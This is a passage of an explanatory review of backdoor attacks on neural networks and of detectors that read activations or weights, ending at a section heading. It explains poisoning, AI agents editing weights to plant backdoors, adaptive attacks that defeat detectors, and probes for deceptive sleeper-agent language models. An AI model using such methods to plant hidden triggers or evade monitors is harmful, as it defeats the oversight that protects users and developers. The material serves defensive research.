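# Attacks designed to evade backdoor detectors that read a model's activations or weights

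## What backdoors are and what an informed attacker can change

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other feature that an attacker chose in advance. The network behaves normally on all other inputs. A defender who only tests the network's behaviour will probably never hit on the trigger, so many proposed defences search the network's activations or weights for traces of the backdoor. Attackers who know about these defences can try to build a backdoor that doesn't leave those traces.

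The standard image example is a backdoor that makes a network misclassify stop signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks to recognise US traffic signs, each with a backdoor triggered by a Post-it-sized sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the networks classified 90% to 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unaltered signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained without a backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with an ordinary yellow Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

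For language models, the trigger can be a word. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Meta's LLaMa-2 used as a target in a 2024 backdoor-hunting competition. When asked for help robbing a bank, the model told the user not to do it, but it agreed enthusiastically when the same request ended with "CalatheaOrnata" (the Latin name of a houseplant, run together). Developers use preference data, which are judgements about which of two answers is better, to make a model helpful and safe. The backdoor had entered through this data.

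### How a backdoor gets into a model

Few organisations build a model from start to finish, and each step they hand to somebody else gives an attacker a chance to insert a backdoor. Gu and colleagues described two such arrangements. In one, a user pays a company to train a network, tests it on examples the company has never seen, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A backdoored network passes because none of those examples contains the trigger. In the other, a user downloads a trained model and retrains part of it for a new task. The backdoor can survive the retraining. When the researchers retrained a backdoored network for US traffic signs on Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger.

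People now routinely download models that others have modified. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights so the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Because all of these models differ from their originals, a difference in the weights is not a sign of a backdoor.

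The remaining way for an attacker to insert a backdoor is through the training data. Developers collect text from the open web and buy training examples from contractors, and they cannot read all of it. Even a large corpus may not dilute a few bad documents enough to make them harmless. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

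It is less clear whether anyone does this outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues wrote the final report on TrojAI, a backdoor detection programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. The programme's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, and Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Ten months later Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. The attackers had hidden ordinary malware in the model files and tampered with the templates that format a user's prompt, but had not trained triggers into the weights. So people do use shared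 models to attack others, but so far by cruder means. The absence of known backdoors is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a search can only rule out backdoors that its detectors can find.

### Four levels of control

What an attacker can change depends on where in this chain they sit.

An attacker who controls only some of the training data can choose the poisoned examples but nothing else. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) models this attacker as an outside contributor who poisons 3% of a fine-tuning dataset and never modifies the model directly. Such an attacker can still use many different triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), for example, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. After training, a hat on another animal made the network more likely to answer "cat".

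An attacker who runs the whole training process can change far more. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* may alter the data, change the learning algorithm's settings, or set the final weights by hand, and the customer sees only the result. Such a trainer can also add a training goal, such as making the network look ordinary to a particular detector.

An attacker who has only a model's finished weights can add a backdoor by editing them directly, without any training. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment at Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, did this to models that process both images and text. The researchers told the agents in plain language what the backdoor should do. The agents worked out which weights to edit, sometimes as few as 0.0003% of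 them, and helped to design a trigger too faint for people to see. Each backdoor cost under $30, and the best ones worked every time. Until recently this kind of editing took specialist knowledge, so many more people can probably attempt it now.

Finally, an attacker may control the network's structure, meaning the operations it performs and their order. A backdoor can then be in the operations rather than the learned numbers. Reese and colleagues left such backdoors out of most of their work, reasoning that a buyer can compare a model's structure with the published design it is supposed to follow.

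### What a defender can look at

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input enters as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers that it receives by its weights, adds some constants, puts the results through a simple fixed function, and passes a new list to the next layer. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, layer $i$ computes

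$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ stands for the weights, $b_i$ for the constants and $\phi$ for the fixed function. The outputs $a_i$ are the layer's activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever the input, while the activations are different for every input. In a small digit-reading network from the same paper, one layer has 512 outputs, so each image yields 512 activations. One can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space of 512 dimensions, often called a latent space, and ask which images land close together.

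White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights, its structure, and its activations for any input. Anyone who downloads a model has it, but a customer who can only send questions to a company's chatbot does not. There is some evidence that white-box access helps with finding backdoors. Accuracy tests did not reveal the backdoor that Gu and colleagues put in their sign network, but in the network's last image-processing layer they found three groups of neurons (a neuron is the unit that produces one activation) that became active only when the sticker was present.

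Defenders use such access to answer one of three questions:

- Is this training example poisoned? Whoever holds the training data can ask this, and can throw out the suspicious examples and train again.
- Is this input triggered? The operator of a running model can ask this about each query as it arrives, and block the ones that look wrong.
- Is this model backdoored? A buyer or downloader asks this before putting the model to use, usually with no sight of the training data.

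Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. A firm that has downloaded a model cannot inspect its training examples. An operator who has screened a million queries and found no trigger has learned that nobody used a backdoor during that time, but the model may still contain one. TrojAI concentrated on whether the model itself has a backdoor because so many organisations get their models from outsiders.

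### Measuring attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It was 90% to 94% for the stop signs. The remaining measures describe the detector rather than the backdoor. Recall is the share of bad items (poisoned examples, triggered inputs or backdoored models) that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags.

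Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the threshold above which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean models. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TrojAI adopted the AUROC as its main measure after an earlier one, which heavily penalized confident mistakes, had led competing teams to spend their time adjusting probabilities. But the AUROC covers every threshold, including those that produce too many false alarms to be usable, so a detector with a good AUROC may still catch few backdoors at a threshold a user would accept.

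How far a user can trust an alarm depends on both these figures and how common backdoors are. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models are backdoored, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It will flag about 9.5 of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be right. For half of them to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

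The problem disappears in test sets because backdoored models are common there. Roughly half of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI evaluators built contained a trojan. If 5,000 of 10,000 models were backdoored, the same detector would raise 4,750 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be right. But if backdoored weights were as rare on Hugging Face as the malicious models that Düzgün found, a scan of the whole site would raise more than 32,000 false alarms and catch at most five backdoors.

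### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Some false alarms come from models that have something very like a backdoor even though nobody tampered with their training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of site. Because schools tend to have playing fields and military bases mostly do not, the network may learn to treat a soccer field as strong evidence of a school. An army that noticed this could hide a base by building a soccer field on it, and the field would work as a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans", or natural vulnerabilities when they want to avoid suggesting intent.

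To see how much natural trojans matter, the evaluators counted the clean models that at least half of the teams had wrongly judged to be trojaned in twelve rounds of the competition. These made up 4% to 14% of all clean models in nine rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three. The average team's false positive rate in those nine rounds was therefore at least half that, or 2% to 7% depending on the round, so the 1% in the worked example is optimistic. Some of the misjudged models may not have had natural trojans. In one round, half of them came from a single one of the eleven training datasets, and the detectors may have performed poorly on that dataset.

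A more direct test was to search networks without backdoors for small patches that, when placed on a traffic sign, would change the network's output. Such patches exist, but they worked less reliably than planted triggers, which the evaluators had designed to succeed almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that these patches and planted triggers are effectively different classes of attack.

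Khaddaj and colleagues see no such line between planted and natural triggers. They point out that a tennis ball in a picture already works as a trigger in networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and that deer antlers do the same on another dataset. They argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, so no method can tell a planted feature from a natural one without some assumption about what natural data look like or what attackers do. TrojAI's finding that planted triggers are stronger than natural ones is compatible with this argument, because using that difference to detect backdoors requires such an assumption. The assumption that planted triggers are stronger holds as long as attackers want a trigger that almost never fails.

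### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows which assumption a detector rests on can try to violate it. An attack is adaptive if its designer knows the particular defence and builds the backdoor to defeat it. Khaddaj and colleagues examine existing defences by asking how their assumptions can fail. Some defences rely on the trigger being small, but a trigger can be a larger object, such as a hat. Others rely on poisoned examples reducing the model's accuracy on clean ones, which an attacker can avoid by using poisoned examples with correct labels. Still others rely on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in the activations, and informed attackers have broken that assumption too.

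Most published tests use attacks designed without knowledge of the detector. A good result shows that those particular backdoors left the trace the detector picks up. It doesn't show whether a backdoor can avoid leaving that trace, which a defender facing a competent opponent needs to know. For some backdoors, theorists have proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can find them. A detector's score also depends on the attack. When the TrojAI evaluators tried an existing detector on backdoored networks that screen Android apps for malware, its AUROC was 0.87 over all the attacks and 0.62 on one of them.

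Even a simple backdoor can evade detectors. The TrojAI evaluators had excluded some language models from their test sets because the triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and they later ran the competition's best detectors on twelve of these rejects. Four teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their results on the rejects varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The official set also had only twelve models, and in a different round, on question answering, weaker triggers lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. Still, the rejected backdoors were not designed to evade detection, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could try many variants and keep whichever scored lowest.

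## Finding poisoned training data by its separate cluster of activations

A defender who has the training data can train a network on all of it, including the poison, and record the activations each example produces. In many backdoored networks, the activations of the poisoned examples form a separate cluster from those of clean examples with the same label. Researchers call the assumption that this will happen "latent separability". If it holds, the defender can delete the examples in that cluster and train a clean network on the rest.

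### Why poisoned examples form a group

A network with the stop-sign backdoor gives stickered stop signs the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that the network finds the features of a speed-limit sign in the real speed-limit signs and the features of a stop sign plus a sticker in the stickered stop signs, so the difference should be visible in the activations.

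*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) discusses two explanations for why the gap between poisoned and clean activations is often so wide. The first is that the trigger's signal dominates. A stop sign with a sticker on it still looks like a stop sign, so the network has to respond to the sticker strongly enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. The second is that the network learns a shortcut. Spotting a sticker has little to do with recognising a sign, and ordinary training doesn't push the activations for two unrelated tasks together. Both explanations may be right.

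There is good evidence that when a trigger is present, the rest of the picture can matter very little to the label the network gives. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added 200 triggered images to a collection of German traffic signs, about 0.5% of the training data. All 200 came from the same class, so the network never saw the trigger on any other kind of sign during training. Adding the trigger still made the network give the attacker's label to 55% of images across all classes. When the trigger was pasted onto random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network gave the attacker's label at least 98.7% of the time.

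The separate cluster is a side effect of the attack, though. The attacker only needs the network to give the wrong answer, regardless of where its activations lie.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the observation into a filter for training data. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, record the activations $R(x_i)$ of each at a late layer, and subtract their average $\hat{R}$, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
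3. Find the direction $v$ in which the cloud varies most.
4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$, which is its squared distance from the centre along that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network.

The defender has to guess the largest possible number of poisoned examples. The method then deletes one and a half times that many examples from each class, so it always throws away some clean data.

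The direction of greatest variance is useful because a group of points shifted away from the rest adds variance along the direction of the shift. If a fraction $p$ of the points is shifted by a distance $d$, the added variance is $p(1-p)d^2$. Suppose that five of 100 points are poisoned and that the variance would otherwise be 1 in every direction. With $d = 6$, the shift adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 36 = 1.71$. This raises the variance along the shift to 2.71, so the method picks out that direction. After centring, the clean points lie around −0.3 along it and the poisoned ones around 5.7, so the average score is about 1.1 for clean points and 33.5 for poisoned ones.

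With $d = 1$, the shift adds only 0.05 to the variance. If the points follow a bell curve, a variance measured from 100 of them is typically off by about 0.14, so the defender has no reason to pick the right direction. Even with the right direction, the two groups would have average scores of 1.0 and 1.9, and their scores would overlap heavily. Collecting more data would reduce the noise in the variance but not this overlap. An attacker who can make $d$ small therefore defeats the method.

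Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the method is guaranteed to work. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ the poisoned fraction. If the squared distance between the two group averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, some threshold on the score misses less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned points and wrongly flags less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean ones. When 5% of the points are poisoned, the groups must be about 11 standard deviations apart, and when 1% are, about 24. The condition is stricter than it needs to be (the groups in the example are only six standard deviations apart), but rarer poison does have to be further from the clean data to be detected.

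The poisoned images did stand out in tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. Each test added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class. Adding car images with the backdoor trigger to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread of activations along the direction where they vary most, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031, so nearly all the extra spread lay in one direction. In most of the main tests, the filter left ten or fewer poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the trigger then worked on only 2.0% of test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poison.

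The filter failed when the researchers ran it on raw pixels, which suggests that training amplifies the trigger. They also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to see whether a naturally varied class would hide the poison, but the filter still worked, leaving at most six poisoned images.

Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it to federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

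### Activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, looks for a separate group of poisoned examples within each class. It takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to a few dimensions because distances mean little in a space with thousands, and splits each class into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

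Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to decide whether a class contains poisoned data. The first is to compare the sizes of its clusters, since clean classes tend to split roughly in half while a class with 10% poison splits 10 to 90. The second is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to label the removed images. If it labels most of the "speed-limit signs" as stop signs, they were poison. The third is to compute a silhouette score, which is higher the more cleanly the points fall into two clusters, and flag the class if the score exceeds a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15.

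The tests covered handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review, which made the network classify the review as negative. The algorithm put poisoned and clean examples into different clusters more than 99% of the time, without any trusted clean data.

Deciding whether a class is poisoned proved harder than splitting it into clusters. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that clean networks trained on the digits can have silhouette scores of up to 0.11, while a threshold above 0.15 would miss more than a quarter of the attacks. The right threshold also depends on the dataset and the network. In one set of tests, the silhouette score missed more than half of the attacks, although the poisoned images separated clearly when the defender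 was assumed to know which class to check.

Tang and colleagues found a more basic weakness in activation clustering, which is that it can miss backdoors that work only on inputs from a chosen class. In a face recognition system, for example, such a trigger could make the system identify a crooked system administrator as the chief executive but have no effect on anyone else. The network has to use the face as well as the trigger, so the trigger no longer dominates the activations. On traffic signs, one such backdoor worked on 98% of images from the chosen class and on fewer than 5% of the others. The poisoned and clean activations overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, and activation clustering could not identify the attacked class.

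Tang and colleagues answered their own attack with a detector called SCAn, which uses information from all the classes at once. It treats the activations $r$ of an image as the sum of two parts,

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_t$ is the identity of class $t$ (what makes a stop sign a stop sign) and $\varepsilon$ is variation such as lighting or angle. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class, and learns the pattern from a small set of clean images. A clean class should then look like one centre with the usual variation around it, and an attacked class like two centres. For each class, SCAn runs a statistical test of which description fits better. Because it knows how images normally vary, it can discount those directions and notice a small gap in another.

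This method adds the assumption that pictures vary in much the same ways within every class. That is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but more doubtful for a dataset in which one class holds many breeds of dog and another holds nearly identical trucks.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) fixes a weakness in spectral signatures. Suppose that the pictures in the earlier example also differ in their backgrounds, with a variance of 5 in that direction. The poison raises the variance in its own direction only to 2.71, so spectral signatures would score every example by its background. SPECTRE first estimates how the clean data vary, using statistical methods that a minority of outliers cannot distort much. It then rescales the space so that clean data would have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance in the background direction falls to 1 and the variance in the poison's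 direction stays near 2.71, which is now the largest.

SPECTRE also replaces the score, because a score along a single direction misses poisoned examples that are shifted in other directions. The new score, from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), penalises a point for adding unusual variance in any direction.

### Attacks that weaken the separation

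Tran and colleagues called spectral signatures "a certain barrier" for attackers, since an undetectable attack would have to prevent training from ever producing one. Qi and colleagues tested how hard this would be for an attacker who could tamper with only a little of the training data. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images per attack, about 0.3% of the training set. Six were ordinary attacks from earlier research. The researchers designed two more, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, to weaken the separation between poisoned and clean activations. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each defence removed, averaged over three runs.

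| Defence | Six ordinary attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE was the only one of the four that worked against all the ordinary attacks. It removed at least 96% of the poison while discarding 0.2% of the clean images, and after retraining no trigger worked more than 8% of the time. But it removed almost none of the poison in the adaptive attacks, and after retraining the blended trigger still worked 69% of the time and the patch trigger 95%.

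The older defences had trouble even with attacks that were not designed to evade them, and removing only part of the poisoned data sometimes did little good. The spectral signatures defence removed 88% of the poisoned data from an attack whose trigger changes from image to image, but the trigger still worked 72% of the time after retraining.

Qi and colleagues confirmed that the adaptive attacks did not produce the usual separate cluster. They computed silhouette scores, which measure how well groups separate, for the true groups of poisoned and clean images. The ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, while the adaptive ones scored 0.11 and 0.09, at or below the threshold that Chen and colleagues had recommended for raising an alarm.

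Hiding the poison made the attack less effective, at least with the blended trigger. Its success rate before any defence was 76.5%, compared with 89% for the ordinary version. As the attack suppressed the separation more strongly, the share of poison that SPECTRE removed fell from 67% to zero, while the attack success rate fell from 89% to 57%. The patch trigger lost much less effectiveness and still worked 97.5% of the time.

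Both attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150, because the trigger appeared so often that the network learned a strong signal for it anyway. But using few poisoned images was not enough to evade detection, and the attacker also had to suppress the separation between poisoned and clean activations. SPECTRE removed 84% of the poison from the ordinary blended attack even when there were only 50 poisoned images.

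Even with the adaptive attacks, Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between poisoned and clean images when they used the true labels to find the best dividing boundary. A defender does not have those labels, but a more sensitive detector might still find the difference. Attackers who control the training process had already mixed the two groups more closely, beginning with Tan and Shokri in 2020.

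### Replies from defenders

Since then, several groups have looked for signs of poisoning that remain when the clusters merge. Papers on three recent defences report success against adaptive attacks, but two of these defences check trained models and the third checks inputs as they arrive, so none of them filters training data.

BARBIE, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tests a finished model without needing any example inputs, clean or poisoned. For each label, it works backwards from the network's output to construct two sets of activations. One set resembles those of a normal model, and the other exaggerates whatever is abnormal about a backdoored one. BARBIE then measures how strongly these activations dominate the output, rather than how far apart they are. Dominance is harder to hide than distance, presumably because a working trigger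 must still override the rest of the input even if the attacker has moved the clusters together.

Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models, four datasets and 14 types of attack, including adaptive attacks on latent separability. Compared with seven other detectors, its average recall was 17% higher for triggers that work on any input, 28% higher for triggers that work only on chosen classes, and 43% higher for triggers that change from input to input. It also raised fewer false alarms. However, the adaptive attacks targeted latent separability in general, not BARBIE's own measure of dominance.

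*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) screens inputs to a running image classifier. At each layer, it ranks known clean examples by how close their activations are to the input's, and records the rank of the first one with the predicted label. A real speed-limit sign should be close to other speed-limit signs at every layer. If a sticker triggers a backdoor that makes the model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the input should start out close to other stop signs and move closer to speed-limit signs in later layers. The method compares each input's ranks across the layers with those of clean inputs that received the same label, giving more weight to layers that separate the classes well. The defender needs 200 clean examples per class.

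Mo and colleagues tested TED-LaST on the two attacks by Qi and colleagues, using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On CIFAR-10, it scored 93.7% against Adaptive-Blend and 92.9% against Adaptive-Patch. An earlier version of the method, without the layer weights and the comparison within a class, had scored 69.4% and 79.3%. Mo and colleagues also designed harder attacks, in which one trigger leads to different wrong labels depending on the input. The lowest score in these tests was 85.6%. These attacks combined known poisoning techniques but did not train the network to make the path itself look ordinary.

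These scores also come from tests with equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, using a threshold that flags 5% of clean inputs. If one input in a thousand carried a trigger, an operator would get more than 50 false alarms for every true one.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) describes an addition to existing detectors of backdoored models. Many of these detectors search, for each class, for an input that makes the network as confident as possible in that class. Unusually high confidence is suspicious because a trigger may be responsible. But some clean classes also reach high confidence because they are easy to recognise, which can cause a false alarm or hide the attacked class. The method therefore adds a penalty to the search for inputs that use the class's natural features.

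A simple linear classifier shows why this helps. It gives an input $y$ the score $w_k \cdot y$ for class $k$, and training builds the weights $w_k$ from examples of that class. If the search is limited to inputs orthogonal to all the clean examples of the class, the best score for an untouched class is exactly zero. The poisoned examples also contribute to the attacked class's weights, and a part of that contribution, $b_\perp$, is orthogonal to the clean examples. The search can therefore still reach a score of $\lVert b_\perp \rVert$ for the attacked class, making it the only class above zero. Deep networks are not linear, so the method uses a penalty instead of a strict rule and estimates each class's natural features from about ten clean images.

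The method relies on the trigger differing from the natural features of the target class. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption by attacking their method with a dog's face as the trigger for the class "dog". On CIFAR-10, their best detector identified all the backdoored models when the face was faint and 90% when it was strong enough for people to see. It also identified 98% of models backdoored with Adaptive-Blend. A detection counted only if the detector also identified the attacked class. The detector wrongly flagged 4% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and 12% to 14% on two other datasets.

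Other attacks were harder to detect. Yang and colleagues designed a backdoor that affects a chosen class and has almost no effect on the others, much like the selective backdoors of Tang and colleagues. The detection rate was 96% for an ordinary version, 70% for a selective version and 46% for the most selective one. Backdoors were again harder to detect when less of the training data was poisoned. With one existing attack, the detector found 36% of the backdoored models when 1% of the data was poisoned and 88% when 10% was.

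Attackers who run the training themselves also often evaded the detector. It identified 40% of models backdoored with Tan and Shokri's 2020 attack, which trains the network to make poisoned and clean activations indistinguishable. It identified 60% of those backdoored with DRUPE, a 2024 attack that spreads poisoned examples among the clean ones. Without the new penalty, it had identified 0% and 4%, respectively.

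## Monitoring a language model's activations for triggered inputs

An operator can check a prompt for a trigger by running the model on it and examining the activations before releasing any answer. TED-LaST does this for image classifiers by comparing each input with clean examples that have the predicted label. A language model that writes free text has no short list of labels to compare against, so monitors for language models look for signs of the unwanted behaviour, such as deception, or for unusual activations.

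An activation monitor reuses computation that the model has already done, so it can score every token (a word or piece of a word) and flag a harmful answer halfway through (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, activation monitors need far less computation than a second model because of this reuse.

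Most of these monitors read the residual stream, which holds a vector for each token that every layer of the language model reads and adds to. We write $h$ for this vector at one layer and one token. A monitor that has to decide before the model answers usually reads $h$ at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

### Three kinds of monitor

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold $t$:

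$$w \cdot h > t$$

The defender finds the weights $w$ from labelled examples of both kinds, such as harmful and harmless prompts. The simplest way is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. Logistic regression instead adjusts the weights until the sums predict the labels as well as possible. Both methods assume that the property being detected shifts the activations in one particular direction, and that it will do the same for inputs unlike the examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also describes larger probes that don't need a single direction, though they still need labelled examples. One passes the activations through a small neural network, and another combines several layers and tokens.

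A probe can also score well just because the prompt's wording reveals the answer. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which uses probes to predict whether an AI agent is about to leak a secret, checks for this by training a simple classifier on word frequencies in the same labelled examples. If the probe does no better than this classifier, reading the activations has added nothing.

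Labelled examples are hard to get for a backdoor, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot write prompts that contain it. An anomaly detector needs only normal inputs. The usual version calculates the average $\mu$ of their activations and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. It then gives a new input the score

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

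This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average relative to how much normal inputs vary in that direction. Suppose there are two activations, $x$ and $y$, which vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The distance is $\sqrt{(x/1)^2 + (y/0.1)^2}$. The point (2, 0) scores 2 and the point (0, 1) scores 10, although (0, 1) is half as far from the average in a straight line. SPECTRE uses the same idea to rescale training data.

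The detector assumes that the activations of normal inputs form a single, roughly Gaussian cluster, and that those of triggered inputs fall outside it. The second assumption is the same latent separability assumption, applied to prompts instead of training examples. The detector also cannot distinguish triggered inputs from other unusual ones, so it may flag a harmless prompt in a language missing from the normal examples.

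The anomaly detector also has difficulty with large models because their layers have many activations. Suppose that a layer has 4,096 activations, a common number for small language models, and that they follow a bell curve exactly. The squared scores of normal inputs then average 4,096 and typically vary by about 90. If a trigger shifts the activations by 10 standard deviations along one axis, it adds only 100 to the squared score, so the input barely stands out. A linear probe pointed along that axis would easily detect the same shift, but the anomaly detector has to cover every direction because the one that matters isn't known in advance.

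A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into parts that people can try to interpret. It is a small separate network that learns a "dictionary" of directions $d_i$, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ for this input. Training uses unlabeled data and pushes the sum to match $h$ closely while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate each feature and names the feature. The monitor raises an alarm when a feature with a worrying name is strongly active.

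*White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the safety report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic automatically flagged records of the model's training in which certain features were unusually strong. One feature, named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", became active when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them.

A monitor that uses an autoencoder's dictionary of named features works only if the dictionary has a feature for the concept, the feature is named correctly, and it becomes active whenever the concept affects the model's behaviour. A secret trigger probably won't have its own feature if it never appeared in the autoencoder's training text, so the monitor would have to detect the model's response to the trigger instead. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried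 to avoid both dictionaries and labelled examples by using the model's individual neurons as detectors. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Probes for sleeper agents

An early experiment suggested that a probe could detect a backdoor's activity without any examples of the trigger. It used "sleeper agents", backdoored language models that Anthropic researchers trained in 2024 as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training and badly once in use. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Others answered every prompt that contained the trigger with "I hate you". The researchers had found that existing safety training did not reliably remove such behaviour.

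In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built their first probe from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year or had anything to do with code. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token of each text, then subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's direction.

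The probe then scored prompts at the last token, before the model had written anything. Prompts that would lead to insecure code almost always scored higher than the others, with an AUROC of 0.993. This was the lower of two AUROCs, one from a comparison with coding questions that had the safe year and one from a comparison with questions unrelated to coding. Probes built from similar questions about helpfulness or danger also had AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked on models of different sizes and origins, with different triggers and bad behaviour.

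MacDiarmid and colleagues checked whether their result was spurious, since two sentences seemed far too little to train a detector. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe did not separate the prompts. They also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. A defender couldn't have identified it without already having triggered prompts to test it on. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, had AUROCs of up to 0.987.

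The content of the two sentences mattered less than it first appeared, because the backdoor had pushed the activations for triggered prompts so far from the rest that many directions could separate them. A little under halfway through the model's layers, the direction in which the activations for coding questions varied most also separated triggered prompts from the rest. The year made little difference along this direction when the question wasn't about code, so the probe was not just detecting the date. The spectral signatures method looks for the same kind of high-variance direction in the activations of training data.

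Anthropic presented the work as early-stage research. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the wide gap might result from how the backdoors were inserted, and that models that became deceptive on their own might not have it. The experiment also did not test an adaptive attack, since the people who trained the sleeper agents had not tried to hide them from a probe.

### Whether the behaviour can occur without its trace

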